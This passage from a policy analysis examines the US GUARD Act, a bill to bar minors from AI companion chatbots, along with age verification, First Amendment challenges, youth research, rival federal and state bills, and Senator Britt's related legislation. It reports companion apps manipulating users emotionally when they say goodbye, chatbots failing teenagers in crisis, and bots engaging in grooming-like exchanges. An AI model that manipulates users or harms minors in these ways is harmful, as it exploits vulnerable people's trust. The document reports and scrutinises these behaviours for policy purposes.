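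The trade group NetChoice, to which OpenAI also belongs, warned that companies would have to build "honeypots" of personal data that criminals could steal. In October 2025, for example, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked an outside contractor may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

The rewrite partly addresses the criticism. It keeps the introduced text's data protections, including the duty to delete age data once a company no longer needs it to verify age or comply with the law. But Britt, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal didn't address the burden on adults in the statements they issued on the day of the vote. A phone's operating system could confirm that its owner is an adult without sharing a name or document, which would resolve much of the objection. The bill permits this but doesn't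 require it. It also gives adults no right to appeal if an age check mistakes them for minors, an omission that EFF had criticized in the introduced text.

EFF also complains that vague definitions and $250,000 penalties would push companies, especially small ones, to shut minors out of chatbots that the bill doesn't ban. That is plausible, because a small developer gains little from a 15-year-old's free account and could lose its business over one. But EFF overstates the danger when it describes state officials as enforcing the fines, since states could not collect them.

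None of the three sponsors answers the point about overblocking in their statements. Blumenthal came closest to explaining the heavy penalties when he told the committee that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. A clearer definition would reduce overblocking while keeping the fines large enough for a large company to notice.

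### The same rule for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old

ITIF, the think tank that opposed the Kids Off Social Media Act, objects that the ban treats every minor alike. Its *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that maturity differs between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and even between two 16-year-olds, so parents should decide. ITIF also argues that companions can help young people practise social skills or get emotional support without the pressure of a real conversation.

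*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out ITIF's alternative. A parent would mark a phone or computer as a child's, and the device would signal this to apps and websites. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child. Parents could also set time limits, privacy settings and content filters. Adults would not have to prove their age, which is an advantage over the GUARD Act. But the signal would not protect a child whose parents never turned it on.

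Hawley told critics of the ban that the bill does not outlaw chatbots and that companies could still offer children age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure. This is a good answer to Cruz, who described the ban as covering all chatbots, but it doesn't explain why the law should treat a 17-year-old like a 7-year-old. Britt's first social-media bill let teenagers hold accounts with a parent's consent, and in her published remarks at the markup she doesn't explain why companion chatbots need a stricter rule.

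EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Under the GUARD Act, the company could not give the child an account. But the bill puts no duties on parents, so the parent could verify an adult account and let the child use it. The company would then treat the child as an adult and not apply any protections it had built for children.

### The First Amendment

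Blumenthal predicted that opponents would rely on the First Amendment but gave no legal answer. The sponsors seem to have expected a challenge, because the rewrite adds a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

The most relevant ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required certain websites with sexually explicit content to verify that visitors were at least 18. The justices upheld the law 6 to 3 because it only incidentally burdened adults' speech, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the harder test, requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means to achieve it.

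The ruling establishes that a government can sometimes make adults prove their age online to keep children away from material they have no right to see. This supports the GUARD Act's sexual-content offence, but it gives much less support to the ban on companions, which would also stop a teenager from discussing chess or grief with a fictional character. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the decision has limited reach because sexual material is the only kind the Constitution protects for adults but not for minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly for that reason.

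Courts have not yet resolved whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined, at an early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told The Fulcrum that chatbot companies have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than social-media companies. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argued that the bill as introduced was unconstitutional.

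The narrower age checks make the bill easier to defend than it was in October, but the ban is still the part most likely to fail. If judges apply strict scrutiny, the government will have to explain, with good evidence, why safer design or parental consent would not protect children well enough.

### What research on minors shows

Many teenagers have tried AI companions, but fewer rely on them for emotional support. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72 percent had used a companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. One in three had used companions for social purposes, including role play, conversation practice, friendship and romance. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, but 80 percent of users spent more time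 with real friends than with companions.

Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. Twelve percent had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and more than half had used them for schoolwork. The surveys' results differ largely because they counted different things. Pew's figure is probably the better guide to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, and even 12 percent would be more than two million people.

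Tests of chatbots' replies give the strongest evidence for treating companions differently. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83 percent of the time and companions 22 percent. General assistants referred the supposed teenager to help in 73 percent of conversations and companions in only 11 percent. The researchers tried each scenario only once per chatbot, and the exact figures may be out of date because companies update their models often, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

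ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative spent 50 hours in 2025 talking to Character.AI's chatbots through accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Both groups campaign against technology companies and were looking for harmful interactions, so an ordinary child might not encounter them at that rate. Still, the tests show that the app's protections for children were easy to get past.

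The research on benefits mostly involves adults. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, including in a week-long study. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who chose to use it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to different styles of chatbot but not to different amounts of use, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. Companions that comfort people for a week may well still be bad for them over a year.

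Two studies that include minors give some idea of who is attracted to chatbots. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those, 93 percent found it helpful, though advice can feel helpful without being good. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot, one that talked like a friend and one that was open about being a machine. Children who preferred the friendlier version reported more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and peers. If that pattern holds outside the experiment, companions appeal most to the children a bad one could harm most, though these children may also benefit most from a good one.

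Some of the harm comes from design choices that companies could change. In a separate study, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that six companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. A rule against such manipulation would help adults too, but the GUARD Act doesn't contain one.

This evidence supports strong safeguards for any chatbot that minors use: crisis referrals that work, no sexual role play, and no manipulation to keep them talking. It supports a ban less strongly. Keeping younger teenagers off companions is a reasonable precaution while the apps handle emergencies so badly, but none of these studies shows that 18 is the right age or that teenagers would be better off without companions. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that much of what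 is known comes from short studies or the companies, and suggests that Congress could fund long-term research. Such research could start with the teenagers who lost their companions when Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors in November 2025.

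## State AI laws, rival bills and Britt's position up to December 2026

In May 2025, months before the GUARD Act was introduced, the House passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It was unusual because Congress had no rules of its own to replace the states'.

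Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz on a softer version of the moratorium, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It would have lasted five years and let states protect children online if their laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She then withdrew her support and moved to delete the whole provision. Most Republican governors also wanted it removed, as did a group of bereaved parents that included Megan Garcia. Garcia said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

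The Senate deleted the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, so Britt voted to remove it. Her vote is weak evidence of her view on preemption in general, because Cruz voted the same way once his compromise had collapsed, and Blackburn argued only that Congress shouldn't block state laws before passing "federally preemptive legislation." Britt may have wanted states to keep regulating AI, or she may have seen that the moratorium had already lost.

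House Republican leaders tried again late in the year, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. The order also called for a national standard that should leave state child-safety laws in place. In March 2026 Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, noted that the administration had just renewed its call for preemption. The repeal bill had five Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones that spring, according to AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026). Britt was therefore not a cosponsor, but this is weak evidence of her view of the order, because few senators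 would cosponsor a bill from the other party to repeal their own president's order. The Senate never voted on the order.

### A federal floor for state laws

Britt is a sponsor of the GUARD Act, which would not affect the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act. The U.S. Senate print shows the same wording in the introduced and reported texts. By sponsoring the bill she accepted this clause, though that doesn't show she asked for it.

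The best argument for the clause is that states have acted while Congress has not. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users whom a company knows to be minors. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a policy vacuum Congress had left.

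The clause would also preserve state remedies that the GUARD Act lacks. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day under the state's companion law, while the Act would not let state attorneys general collect fines. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue, a right the Act would not give families. If Congress passed the ban on companions without protecting state laws, companies would probably argue in court that the ban had displaced both remedies.

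It is less clear what would happen to a state law that is weaker than the GUARD Act in some ways and stronger in others. New York's law, for example, doesn't bar minors from companions as the GUARD Act would, but it does require a procedure for suicidal users, which the GUARD Act doesn't. A company could easily obey both laws, and courts usually let a state law stand in that case unless Congress clearly meant to override it. Still, a company's lawyers could argue that by saving only laws "at least as protective", Congress meant to override the others. Congress could resolve most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence that directs courts to compare the laws provision by provision.

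The main objection is that companies would face different rules in each state. Ambrose warned in August 2026 that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children well. Complying with varied rules is costly, particularly for a small developer who can't afford to have a lawyer read every state's definition of a companion. But many of the differences are easy to manage. If one state requires a reminder every three hours and another every hour, a company can give everyone the hourly one. Contradictory rules are harder to manage, such as when one state requires identity documents and another restricts collecting them, and the GUARD Act's clause does little to resolve these conflicts.

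A federal minimum would also help where state laws are weak. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A state exemption would not excuse a company from the GUARD Act. The clause seems sensible, though Congress could reduce the patchwork of state laws by offering states a clearer definition of a companion than the one in the reported text.

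### The House and Senate packages

Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in the House on April 30, 2026, the day the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it. The House referred the bill, H.R. 8623, to the Judiciary and Energy and Commerce committees (U.S. House, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026). This was an obstacle from the start because Energy and Commerce was already promoting its own child-safety package.

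The House passed that package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The act combines 12 bills and would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Companies would also have to offer parental controls for online games, direct messages and AI chatbots. Parents could use those controls to limit a chatbot, whereas the GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions regardless of what their parents wanted.

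Shortly before the vote, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, negotiated a compromise that lets states pass laws stricter than the package. He called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". Senator Richard Blumenthal's office still accused the House of "wider preemption" than the Senate's version in *Blumenthal on Weak House KIDS Act*, issued after the compromise became public. The two descriptions do not necessarily conflict, since a bill can allow stricter state laws and still displace those that are merely different. On this issue, the House package and the GUARD Act are now closer to each other than either is to the moratorium of 2025.

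Mary Graw Leary, the law professor who had testified to Britt's subcommittee in May, worried instead that the House bill would shield social media companies from the lawsuits that families were starting to win, because it doesn't impose a duty to design products safely, Roll Call reported. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes a "duty of care" that would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to reduce a list of harms, including some mental-health disorders and sexual abuse.

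The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act by unanimous voice vote on August 5. CT Mirror (2026) counted five children's online safety bills on that day's agenda, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the committee advanced four proposals, which dealt with addictive design and AI chatbots. The committee postponed a broader AI framework until after the August recess. Blumenthal and Blackburn had already called the House package "dead on arrival". Britt is not on the committee, so she had no vote.

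Two other pairs of senators introduced chatbot bills that summer. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework meant to make chatbot providers put children's safety and privacy first, prompted partly by children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. On July 30, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill specifically for companion chatbots, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

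| Bill | Main rule for minors | Role for parents |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (reported text) | No access to AI companions under 18 | Cannot consent to an exception |
| KIDS Act | Access to chatbots, with controls | Can use the controls |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety and privacy duties for chatbot providers | Greater control, which is one of the bill's stated aims |
| Husted–Kim bill | No romantic interaction and no encouragement of self-harm | Parental safeguards |

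The Husted–Kim bill is the most useful comparison with the GUARD Act. A 16-year-old could presumably still talk to a fictional character about chess or a bad day at school, but the character could not flirt with her or encourage her to hurt herself. The bill targets the conduct the families described and allows more harmless conversation, so it would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment. However, it relies on safeguards working in every conversation, including long ones, where OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can weaken. The GUARD Act's ban depends mostly on the age check. That makes it safer for children unless companies can make the safeguards work, in which case it takes away more than it needs to.

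Leaving decisions to parents has drawn criticism too. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) objected to another chatbot bill on this point in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. He had also warned that the House package would push companies towards checking ages, because a company that must protect users it knows to be minors has to work out who they are.

### Britt's other bills of 2026

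In August 2026 Britt was still arguing that companies could protect children if they chose to. She said on the fitness trainer Jillian Michaels's podcast that parents had told lawmakers that chatbots urged their children to isolate themselves, discussed suicide with them and gave them instructions for self-harm (Knowles, 2026, *Britt outlines online safety agenda for kids*).

The reported GUARD Act may not fully cover the last of those complaints. Its suicide offence applies to a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" a minor. A chatbot that answers a teenager's question about suicide methods hasn't clearly done any of these, even if the answer is dangerous. The ban on companions would keep the teenager away from some chatbots that might give such an answer, but not from a general assistant that a court decided wasn't a companion.

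On the same podcast, Britt said that when she was growing up, a child who wanted to bet had to know a bookmaker, whereas now betting comes to "the palm of their hand". She and Blumenthal had introduced the Gambling Advertisement to Minors Enforcement (GAME) Act, which would prohibit social media companies and other advertising sites from targeting minors with ads for online sports betting. The FTC would begin enforcing it one year after enactment and could refer repeat offenders to the Justice Department, with penalties of up to $100,000 for each ad delivered to a minor. This penalty is better drafted than the GUARD Act's because it is clear what a court would have to count.

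*U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Richard Blumenthal Introduce Legislation to Shield Youth*, from Britt's office, supports the bill with a 2024 study in which people who began gambling before 18 were 50 percent more likely to develop a gambling problem. The study doesn't show that starting early causes the problem, since impulsive teenagers may both start earlier and struggle more later. But the case for the bill doesn't need much evidence of that kind, because minors can't legally bet on sports and ads aimed at them have little value to anyone except the companies that paid for them.

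Sammy's Law instead relies on parents. Britt introduced it in the Senate with Husted and Mark Warner, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt. The bill is named after Sammy Chapman, who died at 16 after a dealer contacted him through social media and delivered pills containing fentanyl to his home. It would let parents connect outside safety software to a child's social media accounts. The software would warn them about signs of drugs, bullying or eating disorders without showing them all of the child's private messages, according to *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy’s Law to give parents new online safety tools* (Knowles, 2026). Sammy's father said his son would be alive if the law had existed. Nobody can know that, but a parent warned about a dealer's message could act the same day.

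Sammy's Law covers social media accounts, so it probably wouldn't help a parent whose child confides only in a chatbot. It also makes the GUARD Act's strictness a little harder to explain, because Britt trusts parents with better information to make decisions about social media but would overrule them on AI companions.

### From regulators to families

On November 16, 2026, Britt, Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Ending Forced Arbitration of Children Online Act. In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a judge and jury, usually out of public view and with little chance of appeal. Many companies require it in their terms of service, which users accept before any dispute arises.

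The bill would let the person bringing a claim reject such an agreement, or a waiver of the right to sue jointly with others, when a minor's use of a platform led to physical injury, psychological harm or misuse of personal data. A judge, not an arbitrator, would decide whether the law applied. Yaffee (2026) reports in *Katie Britt to Big Tech* that the bill covers any AI system that connects to the internet and that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. That would include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a companion.

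The Texas mother known as "Jane Doe" told senators that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. Under this bill, a family in her position could choose a public trial, where the company might have to hand over internal documents and defend them before a jury. As Yaffee describes it, the bill cancels arbitration agreements and joint-action waivers but not the $100 cap on damages in Character.AI's contract, so the family would still have to persuade a judge to disregard the cap.

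The arbitration bill would let a family decide whether to seek damages and keep any that were awarded. Under the GUARD Act, the US attorney general would decide whether to seek penalties, which would go to the government, and a family could do nothing if the attorney general had other priorities. The arbitration bill also comes closer than the GUARD Act to the liability Britt had called for on CNN.

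It wouldn't create a new legal claim, though. Parents would still have to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong that existing law recognizes, and companies could still raise Section 230 and the First Amendment in their defence. A lawsuit also comes after a child has been hurt. The two bills would work better together, because courts in many states treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A family could then cite a missing age check instead of relying only on arguments about what a careful company would have done.

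The Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee discussed arbitration the next day at a hearing on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, testified that a 2022 law against forced arbitration in sexual-assault cases has gaps, and that Roblox has argued the law covers only completed physical assaults. If a company can move a case into secret arbitration, she argued, the family's right to sue exists "in name only". Roblox responded that "a legal position about arbitration is not a measure of a company's safety record". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the company should be able to choose the forum for a child's claim. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, credits Hawley and Dick Durbin with an arbitration bill that was introduced on the same day as Britt's, has the same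 purpose and may be the same bill.

### The GUARD Act in December 2026

The GUARD Act went on the Senate calendar as No. 406 on May 11, 2026, and appears still to be there in early December, with no floor vote in either chamber. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, and it had 20 sponsors (seven Republicans and 13 Democrats) by the time the committee reported it, so a lack of committee support doesn't explain the delay.

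Floor time is a likelier explanation. A single objection can force days of Senate debate on a bill, and Cruz had said in April that this one needed more work. The rival bills also give congressional leaders a reason to wait for a combined package. The Senate can pass a bill quickly when no senator objects. In March 2026 it unanimously passed COPPA 2.0, a children's privacy bill that Britt had cosponsored from the start, according to Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Applauds Senate Passage*.

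The annual defense bill is one remaining route, because Congress passes it nearly every year and members attach other measures to it. In November the Senate's version included a proposal from Hawley and Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. Mollenkamp does not list the GUARD Act among the measures senators hoped to pass this way.

The GUARD Act will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and win another committee vote without Durbin, who is retiring.
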